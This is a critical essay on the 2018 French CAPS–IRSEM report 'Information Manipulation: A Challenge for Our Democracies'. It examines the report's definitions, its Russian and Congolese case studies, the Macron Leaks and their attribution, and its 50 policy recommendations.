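# The 2018 CAPS–IRSEM report "Information Manipulation: A Challenge for Our Democracies"

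## What the report is and what it means by information manipulation

*Information Manipulation: A Challenge for Our Democracies* is a French report on how states spread false or distorted information to people in other countries, and what democracies can do about it. Two research bodies inside the French government released it in French and English in September 2018. It is just over 200 pages long and ends with 50 recommendations. At the time, Western governments were still dealing with Russia's part in the 2016 US presidential election. France had its own case in the Macron Leaks of 2017, when files hacked from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign were released two days before the final vote.

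CAPS (Centre d'analyse, de prévision et de stratégie) is the policy planning staff of the French foreign ministry, with around twenty diplomats, academics and other experts who write for the minister. IRSEM (Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire) is the research institute of the armed forces ministry and has about forty staff, most with doctorates. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, the lead author, directed IRSEM and had earlier worked at CAPS. The other three authors came from CAPS. Alexandre Escorcia, a career diplomat, was its deputy head. Marine Guillaume, a political scientist, covered cybersecurity and digital affairs. Janaina Herrera, a diplomat, had covered Latin America and human rights and had just left to become consul general in Alexandria.

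### How they made it, and for whom they spoke

The four started a working group on their own initiative in September 2017. According to *Information Manipulation* (Jeangène Vilmer, Escorcia and colleagues, 2018), they first wanted to explore whether France should have an inter-agency task force against information manipulation. The group then broadened its work to cover the problem's causes, consequences and remedies. Its members visited twenty countries, along with the EU, NATO and the OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe), and held about 100 interviews with officials, parliamentarians, intelligence services, academics, NGOs and journalists. They also did interviews in France and read the research literature.

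The interviews give the report a broad but skewed base of evidence. Many of the interviewees worked for ministries and intelligence agencies, which have a professional interest in the threat. All twenty countries were in Europe or North America except Japan and Singapore, although the report has case studies from Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

By June 2018, Escorcia and Jeangène Vilmer (2018) had previewed the main findings in a CAPS journal article, *Les manipulations de l'information, un défi pour nos démocraties*. They had 40 recommendations at that stage. The printed report is dated August and was released publicly in September.

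Both bodies have some autonomy, and the authors write that the opinions are theirs alone, not those of either ministry or of the government. The report was indeed not government policy, but ministers took an interest in it. Foreign minister Jean-Yves Le Drian closed a CAPS conference on 4 April 2018 with a speech that the authors call the most detailed official French statement on the subject to that date. He mentioned the unfinished report and hoped to draw lessons from it. He also used its key term, "information manipulation". The authors had been promoting the term in internal memos since the start of the year, and in May parliament added it to the title of a pending bill. Jeangène Vilmer (2021) recalls in *Préface* that the armed forces minister attended the report's launch.

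### The terms they turned down

Much of the introduction is about vocabulary. The authors thought imprecise terms did practical damage by letting people equate RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with the BBC, or dismiss the whole problem because "everything is propaganda".

"Fake news" was the most common term, in both French and English. It had once referred to satire like *The Daily Show*, but it took on a negative meaning during the 2016 US campaign. Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues reject the term partly because some of the material that worries them is not strictly false. They also object that politicians, including some heads of state, had begun to use it for any news they disliked, which made it a tool against the press.

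The report considers the military terms too broad. "Information warfare" and "political warfare" also militarise information and the study of it. "Hybrid warfare" is broader still, covering everything from conventional fighting and cyberattacks to nuclear intimidation. Jeangène Vilmer softened his position slightly in his 2021 preface to a book by IRSEM colleagues with "information wars" in its title. He accepted the phrase because Russians and Americans use it, but warned that it makes a daily activity sound confined to wartime.

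"Information Manipulation" also rejects the word "propaganda", on the grounds that it implies defending an alternative view of the world, while current campaigns mostly disparage other people. But the report's chapter on Latin America describes how RT's Spanish-language partnerships spread a common world view built on anti-imperialism and criticism of liberalism. That is propaganda in the report's own sense, so its reason for dropping the word applies to only some campaigns.

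"Influence" and "public diplomacy" are unsatisfactory terms because neither activity is wrong in itself, and every state that can afford to promote its views abroad does so. The report objects to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik because they manipulate information, not because they give a Russian point of view. This distinction is harder to apply than to state, and Jeangène Vilmer (2021) acknowledged in *Panorama des mesures prises contre les manipulations de l'information* that it is difficult to know where influence stops and interference starts.

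The report calls "disinformation", the deliberate spread of false information, the least bad of the usual terms, but still finds it both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it includes harmless inventions, such as Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which the report says caused panic without any hostile intent. It is too narrow because a story can also mislead through exaggeration, slant, emotional presentation or the withholding of facts. The report notes that a manipulator usually does not care whether something is true, as long as it has the desired effect.

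### Two definitions

The report settles on the word "manipulation", which it treats as deliberate and clandestine. The manipulator intends harm, and the victims do not know what is happening to them. The report then gives two slightly different definitions.

The summary gives the shorter one, "intentional and massive dissemination of false or biased news for hostile political purposes". Escorcia and Jeangène Vilmer had already used this formula in June. The introduction instead sets three criteria, and a case has to meet all of them:

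- there is a coordinated campaign;
- it spreads information that is false or "consciously distorted";
- behind it lies a political intention to cause harm.

The summary's definition requires scale, while the introduction's requires coordination. A forged letter that five accounts push to a few hundred soldiers could meet the introduction's three criteria without being massive, and one person's malicious rumour could become massive without any coordination. The definitions also describe the content differently. The summary includes biased content, so a partisan newspaper that believes everything it prints comes close to meeting its definition if the paper is hostile and widely read. The introduction's phrase "consciously distorted" excludes that newspaper, because somebody has to know that the account is distorted. The introduction's definition is more careful and the better one to hold the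 report to, but it still has a gap. Authentic emails stolen and published to hurt a candidate are neither false nor obviously distorted, yet the report lists leaks among the main means of manipulation. The definition covers them only if selective publication counts as distortion.

The report also uses "coordinated" loosely, to mean a set of signs more than an operation in which some people give orders and others carry them out. The French original, the French Foreign Ministry's *Les manipulations de l'information*, is more exact than the translation. It describes a *faisceau d'indices*, a body of converging indications, that different human and automated sources are acting at the same time across several media and all tend to spread the same "problematic" content. The English version leaves out the simultaneity. Some readers missed the looser meaning. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom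 in Europe, for example, explains the criterion in its summary as "an orchestrated operation", the reading that the report plays down. The looser test is useful because outsiders seldom see the orders, but it can also flag ordinary popular causes, which lead many people to post the same thing at once.

The intention to harm is political in a wide sense. It covers attempts to discredit an election, ruin a large company's reputation abroad or turn a population against a foreign military operation. The report excludes schemes with no political or hostile aim, whereas the EU's High Level Group on fake news and online disinformation, an expert panel, included falsehoods spread for profit in its March 2018 definition. The report acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. Teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles ran pro-Trump sites in 2016 because those earned the most from advertising,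 but the effect was political whatever their motives.

### Why only foreign states

The report classifies manipulation by whether it comes from inside or outside the target country and by whether a state or someone else is behind it. It limits itself to cases where a state acts on the population of another state, which it calls interference, and leaves governments that manipulate their own citizens to human rights NGOs. The report discusses non-state groups mainly as relays for states, although it includes short passages on the jihadist group ISIS and on ethnic and religious rumours in Indonesia.

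They set this limit because they could not cover everything and their employers deal with foreign affairs and defence. The definition itself does not require the manipulator to be a foreign government, and by 2021 Jeangène Vilmer was stressing that the threat came neither only from Russia nor only from states. The limit also keeps a foreign ministry's analysts from passing judgment on ordinary political argument, a benefit the report does not discuss at length. One of the report's own cases shows why that matters.

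### The Goma campaign

On 2 January 2018 a campaign under the hashtag #BoycottFrance began in Goma, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its call opened with the words "To condemn is not enough." President Joseph Kabila had stayed in office after his mandate ran out in December 2016, and on 31 December 2017 security forces had fired live rounds at church-led marches, killing several people. The UN Security Council's *La situation concernant la République démocratique du Congo* (2018) records a condemnation of that repression at a meeting on 9 January.

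The call came from Lucha, a Congolese citizen movement. Its campaigners sign a commitment to values such as non-violence, according to IBTimes UK's *Nearly all Congolese identify with Lucha youth movement as political crisis looms*. Two cartoons by Thembo Kashauri, who draws as Kash, circulated with the call. The Standard, in *Amazing*, described him as the country's best-known political cartoonist and the creator of scathing parodies of Kabila. In the cartoons, Kash accused France of propping Kabila up, and drew a barrel of Total oil, a machine gun and skulls that recalled the Rwandan genocide. Other messages compared the Institut français, the French cultural centre, to an intelligence cell set up to loot the Kivu region.

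Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues include this among their cases of information manipulation and call it an attack. Does it meet their criteria?

The boycott meets the report's criterion of coordination, which requires little. A movement, a cartoonist and many sympathisers spread one message over the same few days. But the report identifies no automated accounts, false identities or hidden funder, and without those the criterion describes any protest with a hashtag. The boycott also meets the criterion of intent to harm, because a boycott is supposed to hurt its target and the report counts damage to reputation as harm.

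Whether the campaign counts as information manipulation then depends on whether its content was false or consciously distorted. Its weakest claim is the one about the Institut français, and the report cites nothing that would support it. If the people who made it meant it literally, they made a grave accusation without evidence. The rest is harder to call false, because the report accepts that Total was negotiating with the Congolese government and that a French training institute, Themiis, was working in the country. The report objects that the campaign tied these facts to French diplomacy when no causal link existed.

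In *Kabila en RDC, Déby au Tchad*, a 2018 issue of the monthly Billets d'Afrique, Adélaïde Sauveur argued that France was helping Kabila. Total wanted a longer exploration permit near Lake Albert, and a trade newsletter had written in December that France was benefiting from good relations with Kabila's government. Themiis employed former French officers to train senior Congolese officials, while France kept up its own military and police cooperation. Critics also accused Paris of slowing or blocking EU sanctions. The monthly's publisher, Survie, is a partisan source that campaigns against French policy in Africa, and it inferred official French backing for Themiis without documenting it. Wondo Omanyundu, in *How far President Macron wants to go in his military support*, also accused France of discreetly helping Kabila. These accusations make it likely that the people who shared the cartoons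 believed them, though they don't prove the cartoons right. The report offers no evidence that Lucha or Kash knew the picture was distorted. Without that knowledge, the cartoons don't meet the second criterion, except perhaps in the line about the Institut français.

The campaign was also conducted openly, since Lucha posted under its own name and Kash was a public figure. The French embassy was in contact with both. The report calls this a paradox, but the contact reads more naturally as a sign that the embassy knew these critics. The report's own foreign-state limit puts the Goma campaign outside its subject, because Congolese activists were addressing Congolese readers and the report names no government behind them.

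Including the passage was probably a lapse more than a deliberate move. It takes up about a page, no member of the group had visited the country for the study, and the English text uses "fake news", a term the introduction rejects. The report does not call for any ban, though it discusses ways to "get rid of" such content as well as better communication. Still, the target was the foreign ministry, and three of the four authors worked for its planning staff. An analyst can observe coordination and hostility, but protest involves both. Manipulation differs from protest because it involves deceit, either about the facts or about who is speaking, and an offended institution is badly placed to judge that from the outside.

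### The EU's later term

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, later adopted its own term, "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). The term covers a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, mostly legal, that threatens or could damage values, procedures and political processes. The actors may be states or non-state groups, including their proxies.

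The report's concept of information manipulation and the EU's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) both rest on intention and coordination, and both avoid the term "fake news". They differ mainly over content. The report's criteria include false or distorted information, while FIMI is defined by behaviour, so a network of fake accounts can qualify even if everything it posts is true. FIMI can therefore cover leaks of authentic material, which the report's criteria miss. FIMI also includes non-state actors, which the report sets aside, and it covers potentially damaging activity, whereas the report requires an intention to harm. This makes FIMI vaguer, since much legitimate politics could damage someone's political process.

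The EU may have borrowed the shared vocabulary from the French report. EU vs Disinfo, a website run by the EU's diplomatic service, repeated the definition from the report's summary when it covered the report. Jeangène Vilmer wrote in his 2021 preface that people abroad were increasingly adopting the French expression, notably in English, but he did not mention FIMI. Neither piece establishes that the EU term comes from the report. Some of the similarity may have an older common source, because the EU's own expert group had rejected the term "fake news" in March 2018, five months before the French report went to print, and the report cites the group as a precedent.

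## The Russian operations and the Macron Leaks

Most of the report's cases are Russian, although its definition of information manipulation names no country. It devotes only a few pages to China. Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues argue that the Kremlin has kept the Soviet Union's methods but dropped its ideology.

### Soviet methods without the ideology

The methods go back to 1923, when the Soviet secret police set up a disinformation unit. The KGB later spread stories that the CIA had killed President Kennedy and that the United States had created the AIDS virus. Soviet officers called this work "active measures", a term that also covered agents of influence and the infiltration of trade unions and youth groups. In 1982 the head of the KGB ordered all his agents to use active measures against Ronald Reagan's re-election.

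According to the report, Soviet propagandists wanted converts, while their successors want to weaken and divide. The report cites the television channel Russia Today as an example. Moscow founded it in 2005 to improve Russia's image, but it failed to shift foreign opinion during the 2008 war in Georgia. The next year Moscow renamed it RT and turned it towards discrediting opponents. The Kremlin regards these efforts as self-defence, because it believes the West organised the Arab Spring and the revolutions in Georgia and Ukraine.

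Russia has no doctrine to promote, so it can back the far left and the far right at once and spread contradictory stories. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Russian media variously blamed a fentanyl overdose, an American plot, a Ukrainian plot and his daughter's future mother-in-law. In the United States, a Russian-run Facebook account called Blacktivist drew 360,000 likes, more than the official Black Lives Matter account. The report compares this to blowing on embers. It argues that Russia seldom creates a crisis but aggravates existing tensions, which often have legitimate grounds.

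RT's anti-imperialist message in Latin America is an exception to the report's claim that Russia has given up "any pretense of ideology". The broader point about division is better supported, because the contradictory stories would be a poor way to convert anyone.

The report attributes 80% of "influence efforts" in Europe to Russia, and the rest mainly to China, Iran and jihadist groups. The figure is an estimate by European officials, sourced in a footnote to a single interview in Brussels in September 2017. The report doesn't say what counts as an effort or who did the counting. It also cites a study of the French election by the research firm Bakamo, which examined 800 websites and nearly 8 million shared links and found no foreign influence except Russia's. But Bakamo published that study in April 2017, before the Macron Leaks, in which, according to the report, American activists played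 a large part.

The report also warns against blaming Russia for everything. It says that people exaggerate Russia's capabilities and that RT's audience is far smaller than the BBC's or CNN's. It rejects Russia as a catch-all explanation for Brexit or Donald Trump's election, since such an explanation would let democracies ignore their own part in losing the public's trust. This warning is somewhat at odds with an earlier passage, which ties all recent interference attempts in Western votes "directly or indirectly" to Russia.

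### The Lisa case

In January 2016 a 13-year-old girl in Germany disappeared for 30 hours. She was one of the Russlanddeutsche, descendants of German settlers in Russia who moved to Germany after reunification. When she returned, she said that three men of Arab appearance had abducted, beaten and raped her. Russia's main national channel reported the story, followed by RT and Sputnik, and far-right groups spread it on social media. Russlanddeutsche and neo-Nazis then protested together at demonstrations organised on Facebook.

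The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, twice accused the German authorities of hiding the truth out of political correctness. His German counterpart, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, accused Russia of political propaganda. Investigators finally established that the girl had lied and had spent the time at a friend's house.

Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues conclude that the story grew because the rebuttal came too late, and that governments need to respond quickly. That is plausible, but they don't say when the German police learned the truth or when they made it public, so a reader can't judge how much time a faster response would have saved. The case fits the image of the embers, since the false story began with a frightened or evasive teenager, not a Russian agency.

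### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, was a more deliberate operation. Russian journalists exposed it in 2013 by applying for jobs there. By 2015 it employed hundreds of young Russians on twelve-hour shifts. Its bloggers wrote posts, its news editors referred to those posts, and its trolls commented underneath. A "foreign bureau" briefed staff on American arguments over race, guns, immigration and gay rights. The agency began targeting the United States around April 2014, and during the 2016 campaign it received about $1.25 million a month.

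The report says that the Internet Research Agency's Facebook accounts reached at least 126 million Americans. It also says the Kremlin financed the agency, but acknowledges that the February 2018 US indictment of the agency and its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, did not accuse the Russian government or claim that the agency had swayed the vote.

The number of people a message reaches is a poor measure of its effect. The report calls measuring effectiveness "almost impossible", because too many other things influence what people do after seeing a message. Based on interviews and reading, it argues that manipulation rarely creates new opinions, but sows doubt and sometimes turns passive convictions into action, including votes. It also suggests that manipulation may have the indirect aim of provoking governments into restricting civil liberties. Elsewhere the report is less careful, and treats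 the growth of troll factories and government countermeasures as a sign that manipulation works, though this growth shows only that people on both sides believe it does.

### Did it change votes?

Better evidence came five years later from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), which studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and October 2016 and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts by everyone these people followed and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign influence operations.

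An estimated 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed carried about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

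Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in views on eight policy issues, perceived polarisation or vote. Compared with no exposure, actual exposure was associated with a predicted fall of 0.18 percentage points in voting for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. A 0.78-point rise would be about the size of Trump's margin over Hillary Clinton in Wisconsin, one of the closest states. But only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller.

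The study did not assign the posts at random, so it cannot rule out a causal effect. The researchers knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They did not study Facebook, where the 126 million figure comes from, and they note that this figure counts users who could have seen the agency's content over two years. They also did not test the effect of the emails stolen from the Democrats, which was a different kind of operation.

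Even so, the result is a good reason not to measure influence by audience size. It is more consistent with the report's modest claim that manipulation seldom creates opinions than with its stronger warnings. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which resembles the indirect harm that the French report warns about.

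### The Macron Leaks

The 2017 French presidential election is the report's most detailed case. The report uses the name "Macron Leaks" for both a campaign of several months against Emmanuel Macron and the release of files that ended it. Jeangène Vilmer (2019), the report's lead author, gives the fullest account of the events in *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, published by IRSEM and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

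The attacks intensified in early February, when a financial scandal damaged the conservative candidate François Fillon and made Macron a front-runner. On 4 February Sputnik published an article presenting Macron as a "US agent" backed by a rich gay lobby. Its source was a pro-Russian French member of parliament. Sputnik and RT seldom invented stories outright and more often quoted hostile politicians without checking their claims. In March a forged article on a copy of the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir*'s website said that Saudi Arabia favoured Macron. Meanwhile, members of the American alt-right, a loose far-right movement active online, were working in private chatrooms to help Marine Le Pen, the National Front candidate, and shared instructions for setting up fake French accounts.

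On Wednesday 3 May, two hours before the final televised debate, an anonymous user posted two forged documents on 4chan, an American message board. The documents suggested that Macron had a company in Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. American alt-right accounts took the story to Twitter, where about 7,000 accounts soon spread it. Shortly before 11 p.m., Le Pen said on air that she hoped nobody would find out that Macron had an offshore account in the Bahamas. Journalists quickly showed that the documents were fake.

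The stolen files appeared two days later. Since at least December 2016, hackers had been sending Macron's staff emails that linked to fake login pages. One email came from an address that differed by one letter from that of Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital manager. The hackers got into the accounts of at least five people close to Macron, including his speechwriter and campaign treasurer.

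They uploaded the files to the online library Archive.org. On Friday 5 May, links appeared on the text-sharing site PasteBin at 7:59 p.m. and on 4chan at 8:35. William Craddick, an American who ran the site Disobedient Media, tweeted a link at 8:47. Two minutes later the pro-Trump activist Jack Posobiec added the hashtag #MacronLeaks. WikiLeaks gave it an international audience at 9:31, and Le Pen's French supporters joined in only after that. Macron's campaign issued a statement at 11:56, four minutes before the legal pre-election silence began.

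The release was 9 gigabytes compressed and 15 uncompressed, which is why accounts differ on its size. It included more than 21,000 emails, most of them dull. Jeangène Vilmer writes that the hackers had altered some files to hint at cocaine use and a gay underwear mailing list. The hashtag appeared in almost half a million tweets within a day, but that number overstates support for the leak. By Saturday many of the tweets were in French, and many mocked the leak or linked it to Russia.

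### Where the operation stopped

To show how far the operation got, Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues use a model by the Finnish researcher Mika Aaltola, who divided election meddling into five stages:

1. spreading disinformation to deepen suspicion and division;
2. stealing sensitive data;
3. leaking it through supposed activists or whistleblowers;
4. laundering it through the mainstream media;
5. secret collusion between the foreign state and a candidate or party.

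According to "Information Manipulation", the 2016 operation in the United States went through all five stages, although the investigation into collusion was still running when the report was written. In 2017, the operation in Germany stopped at the second stage, and the one in France stopped at the third because the French press would not pass on the stolen material.

This describes the stolen emails well. It is less accurate for the forged bank papers, which went from 4chan, an anonymous message board, to a presidential debate in under four hours. Le Pen did not cite the documents, but she brought the rumour to an audience that 4chan could not have reached. If "Macron Leaks" means the whole campaign, as the report proposes, part of it came close to the fourth stage.

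### Who was responsible

The report concludes that the evidence taken together points to Moscow, while accepting that no single clue proves it. France had not publicly blamed anyone for the attack when the report appeared. In June 2017 the head of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, had said the attack was so simple that almost anyone could have done it. *The Macron Leaks*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the culprits might never be known.

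| Clue | Why it is not proof |
|---|---|
| The uploader used the same German email provider as the hackers who attacked Angela Merkel's party in 2016 | The provider has over 11 million active users |
| The security company Trend Micro attributed the phishing to APT28, a hacking group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service | Whoever sent the phishing emails need not have organised the leak |
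| Spreadsheets in the leak carried Cyrillic metadata naming an employee of a Russian contractor whose clients include the FSB security service | Somebody could have planted it to incriminate Russia |
| The forged bank papers came from Canon machines, one of them worth over $100,000 | A company or print shop could own one too |
| The pro-Kremlin propagandist Konstantin Rykov said that "we" had succeeded with Trump but not with Le Pen | He may have been boasting |
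| Facebook found two dozen accounts spying on Macron's circle and linked them to Russian agents | Spying on a campaign is not the same as leaking its files |

There was also evidence for an American role. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a cybersecurity firm had linked the forged bank papers to Andrew Auernheimer, an American neo-Nazi hacker. The person who posted them had a Latvian internet address, but BBC's *Macron Leaks* quoted a journalist who thought it was probably a disguise. On Friday morning the same person promised more material. The report takes this as evidence that the same people were behind the forgeries and the leak. It could also mean that the forger had been tipped off or had found the files on Archive.org. Craddick also knew of the leak early, announcing it almost an hour before it reached 4chan.

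A mixed group of people spread the material. One study in the report found that 75% of the accounts that passed on at least three rumours overlapped with Russian-speaking communities. But researchers cited by Jeangène Vilmer counted only 1.5% of the 23,036 accounts that later discussed #MacronLeaks as potential active supporters of Russian information activities, though these tweeted about twice as much as the others. He concluded in 2019 that Russian intelligence and the American alt-right had both taken part.

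The case against Russia has become stronger since the report was published. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russians on charges that included hacking meant to disrupt the French election. *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, identifies them as officers of the GRU's Unit 74455. The charges were only accusations, and a trial was unlikely because the six lived in Russia. The French foreign ministry waited until April 2025 to publicly accuse the GRU of using APT28 to try to destabilise the 2017 election. Both governments had access to intelligence that could not be published in the report, and both blamed the GRU. That makes Russian responsibility for the hacking much more likely than the 2018 clues did alone, but it does not settle who forged the bank papers.

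### Why it failed

Macron won with 66.1% of the vote. Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues attribute the operation's failure to France's political and media structure, luck, good anticipation and good reaction. They draw 15 lessons from the anticipation and reaction.

The structural causes are the weakest part of the report's explanation for why the leak failed. The report says that a two-round election makes meddling harder because nobody knows who will reach the second round, but the leak came after the first round, when the finalists were known. It also credits a French habit of rational doubt, which it traces to Descartes and calls part of the national "DNA", although it earlier cites a scholar who thinks that a debased form of Cartesian doubt feeds conspiracy theories. The strength of the mainstream press is a better explanation, since most traditional outlets declined to publish the leaked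 contents.

*Information Manipulation* uses "luck" to mean the attackers' mistakes. The hackers released boring files, left too little time for the files to spread, and relied on accounts that tweeted in English to French voters.

Six of the lessons are about anticipation. French officials had studied the American failures of 2016. ANSSI and the commission that supervises presidential campaigns warned parties, journalists and the public, and every party except the National Front attended ANSSI's security workshop. Ministers warned Moscow publicly, and President François Hollande warned Vladimir Putin privately. The government also dropped electronic voting for citizens abroad and helped pressure Facebook, which deleted tens of thousands of suspicious accounts.

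The other nine lessons are about how to react. Macron's team disclosed the hacking, answered posts about the leak, joked about it and described the files as normal campaign business. It had already refused accreditation to RT and Sputnik. Prosecutors opened an investigation within hours, and the election commission asked the media not to report the contents. Two of the nine lessons are really about preparation. The team had planted false documents and passwords for the hackers to find, and it had kept sensitive matters out of email.

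Many of these measures were sensible, but the election result doesn't show that they worked. IBTimes UK's *'Guilt by volume'* (2017) noted that Macron was already polling above 60% when the leak came. To reverse the result, about a quarter of his voters would have had to switch to Le Pen in two days. A far more damaging leak, against a country with no defences, would probably have failed too.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the campaign's defence from that of the leak's dull content. The emails may have been dull partly because staff saved delicate subjects for face-to-face meetings. But the stolen emails went back to 2009, long before the campaign, and the older ones contained no scandal either. The planted documents add to the difficulty, because an absurd file could have discredited the leak whether the campaign or the hackers had written it.

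In July 2017, WikiLeaks put the emails online in a searchable archive. The pre-election silence was long over, and journalists had ample time to read them. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the continued use of the hashtag did not hurt Macron's government. If the leak had failed mainly because it came late or because the press held back, the archive should have done more damage. This is partial evidence that the leak failed mainly because the emails contained little that was damaging, so a leak from another campaign could do more harm if its emails were compromising.

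## The 50 recommendations and their reception

Seven of the report's 50 recommendations are general, 21 are for governments, 13 for civil society and nine for private actors, mostly the big online platforms. The recommendations vary widely in length, from more than two pages on media literacy to a few lines on the advice to "remember what we are fighting for".

Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues consider recommendation 8, "Avoid heavy handedness", the most important for governments. They want journalists, NGOs and platforms to be the first line of defence, with the state helping from the background. Their reasons are partly practical, since people who distrust elites will treat an official correction as propaganda. They quote the head of a British Foreign Office unit, who warned in 1952 that obvious government attempts to influence opinion were "worse than useless". That unit was secret, so its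 head may simply have preferred covert influence.

The full list gives governments more to do than this principle suggests. A state would have to make companies carry out even most of the recommendations for private actors, and number 42 calls for "decisive political pressure" on platforms. The state could avoid becoming an arbiter of truth by regulating how companies behave and leaving content alone, but some of the recommendations also cover content.

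### What governments should do

In recommendation 9, the authors call for a permanent national body to detect and counter information manipulation. They leave open which ministry should run it and expect some rivalry over the choice. A small group from the foreign, defence and interior ministries and the intelligence services would form its core, with at least a few people working on the subject full time. This group would bring in other ministries, members of parliament and civil society when needed. It would write warning notes and thematic studies, and could publish an annual report, as Estonia's security service already did. Its existence should be public, because transparency helps to dispel conspiracy theories. The authors describe the staffing in detail but don't say who would check the body's judgments, although their own mistake over the Goma boycott suggests that somebody should.

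Recommendation 10, on monitoring, is hard to reconcile with the light touch of number 8. It calls for governments to place accounts inside "risk communities", meaning extremist, conspiratorial and religious groups, some only to listen and others to join the discussion. Analysts would then map each community to identify its influential members. If members compete for recognition, for example, removing a leading figure achieves little because somebody else takes over. Once analysts have found the source of a manipulation, the state could expose it, get it suspended or launch a cyberattack on it. The state could also train the people who run more reasonable accounts with large audiences, and discredit false stories through those accounts.

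The authors warn in the same passage that clandestine operations can destroy a government's credibility if exposed. But an official could hardly join a conspiracy forum openly, and a friendly account that rebuts a story on the state's behalf is also hidden influence. Recommendation 6 is that democracies resist counter-propaganda and rely on well-timed facts, but the methods in recommendation 10 would make it harder to believe that they do.

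In recommendation 12, on legislation, the authors want states without a law against "fake news" to pass one, although they had rejected that term. They also want stricter penalties for media misconduct, on the model of the British regulator Ofcom, which had sanctioned RT several times. They suggest that states consider making foreign media register, as the United States does. They compare registration to tracing the origin of food, and argue that it isn't censorship because the outlets can still circulate. They warn that overregulation is a trap, since Russia would benefit from the resulting quarrels, but they don't say where overregulation begins.

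Recommendation 19, "Marginalize foreign propaganda organizations", caused the most trouble. It says governments should first call such outlets what they are, as Macron did beside Vladimir Putin at Versailles in May 2017, when he accused RT and Sputnik of "lying propaganda". They should then stop accrediting them or inviting them to press conferences for journalists. The report does not propose a ban. Macron's campaign had already refused to accredit the two outlets, but while a candidate can choose whom to talk to, a ministry that decides who counts as a journalist comes closer to the "Ministry of Truth" that the report says it doesn't want. The recommendation is also carelessly worded, since it uses the word "propaganda" and would exclude "organs of influence" after the introduction had rejected that word and accepted influence as legitimate.

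The recommendations on education and research are less contentious. In recommendation 17, the authors ask for media literacy teaching at every age, because lessons for children take years to take effect. Children would invent false stories to learn how easily adults can do it, and would practise arguing online. University students would take a first-year course on analysing texts, images and sources. The authors admit that teachers lack the training and the time, and they offer no evidence that such lessons make people harder to fool. In recommendation 18, they ask states to fund doctorates, postdoctoral projects and conferences, above all on Russia and its neighbours. This proposal is sensible, although research institutes such as IRSEM stood to gain from the funding.

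### Journalism and the platforms

In recommendation 35, the authors suggest that news organisations win back trust by disclosing who funds them, what their reporters know about a subject and how they found their sources. The model is the Trust Project, a consortium that includes *The Economist* and *The Washington Post*. In recommendation 47, the authors want platforms to help pay for quality journalism, for example by funding fact-checking, because the platforms have taken most of the advertising money that used to support the press.

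Recommendation 48 is that platforms should also fund independent research without influencing its direction. The authors add that researchers need the companies' data to measure what a campaign has achieved, which they had seldom been able to do themselves.

Recommendation 45, the best of the platform proposals, borrows the idea of a "threat actor" from cybersecurity. Instead of removing posts one at a time, platforms would look for accounts with a common chain of command or shared infrastructure, identify the hostile group behind them and delete everything it runs, as Facebook did with the Internet Research Agency's pages. They would also warn the people and organisations a campaign was targeting, and give them a hotline. This fits the report's principle better than recommendation 19 does, because nobody has to rule on whether each post is true. But it lets a private company decide who is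 hostile, and the report proposes no appeal.

### The objections

Jeangène Vilmer and colleagues answer 13 objections, which they sort into four kinds: claims that the cause is irrelevant, claims that the solutions don't work, claims that the solutions threaten liberties, and "polemical arguments".

The authors answer the objection that states have always manipulated information by saying that social networks have made it faster and cheaper and that non-state actors play a larger part. They also repeat that Russia no longer seeks converts. The change in technology alone answers this objection. Their response to the charge that people exaggerate the effects is weaker. They cite the Lisa case, which they say fed anti-migrant feeling in Germany, but they don't measure that feeling. They also contrast Barack Obama's silence in 2016 with Angela Merkel's public warnings, which assumes that the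 warnings made the difference. The later Twitter study by Eady and colleagues gives the charge of exaggeration more support than it had in 2018.

"Information Manipulation" answers the claim that platforms are neutral by saying that a knife is neutral too, and can still kill. This concedes too much, because it accepts that platforms are neutral even though their algorithms choose what each user sees. The authors themselves want schools to teach this.

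Critics of the proposed solutions say that media literacy only reaches people who are already careful. The report answers that manipulation sows doubt well beyond conspiracy theorists, and that the wider public can learn to resist it. This is a fair reply, though it leaves out the people most exposed. Critics also fear that ranking reliable media would send distrustful readers to outlets left off the list. The report promises transparent and inclusive criteria, a weaker answer because these are unlikely to win over somebody who distrusts the whole establishment. A third objection is that the subject distracts from the concentration of media ownership. The report points out that Macron had raised conflicts of interest between owners and editors in a speech, but this does little to address the problem.

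The section on liberties is the least convincing. It notes that Egypt closed 21 websites on the pretext of fake news, then responds by describing the safeguards in the French bill then before parliament. The bill would apply only during election campaigns and rely on judges and an independent regulator, and media and civil society were helping to draft it. These safeguards would not help journalists in Egypt, and they had not persuaded the French Senate, which had blocked the bill. *Diplomacy dies in darkness*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the bill controversial and ambiguous.

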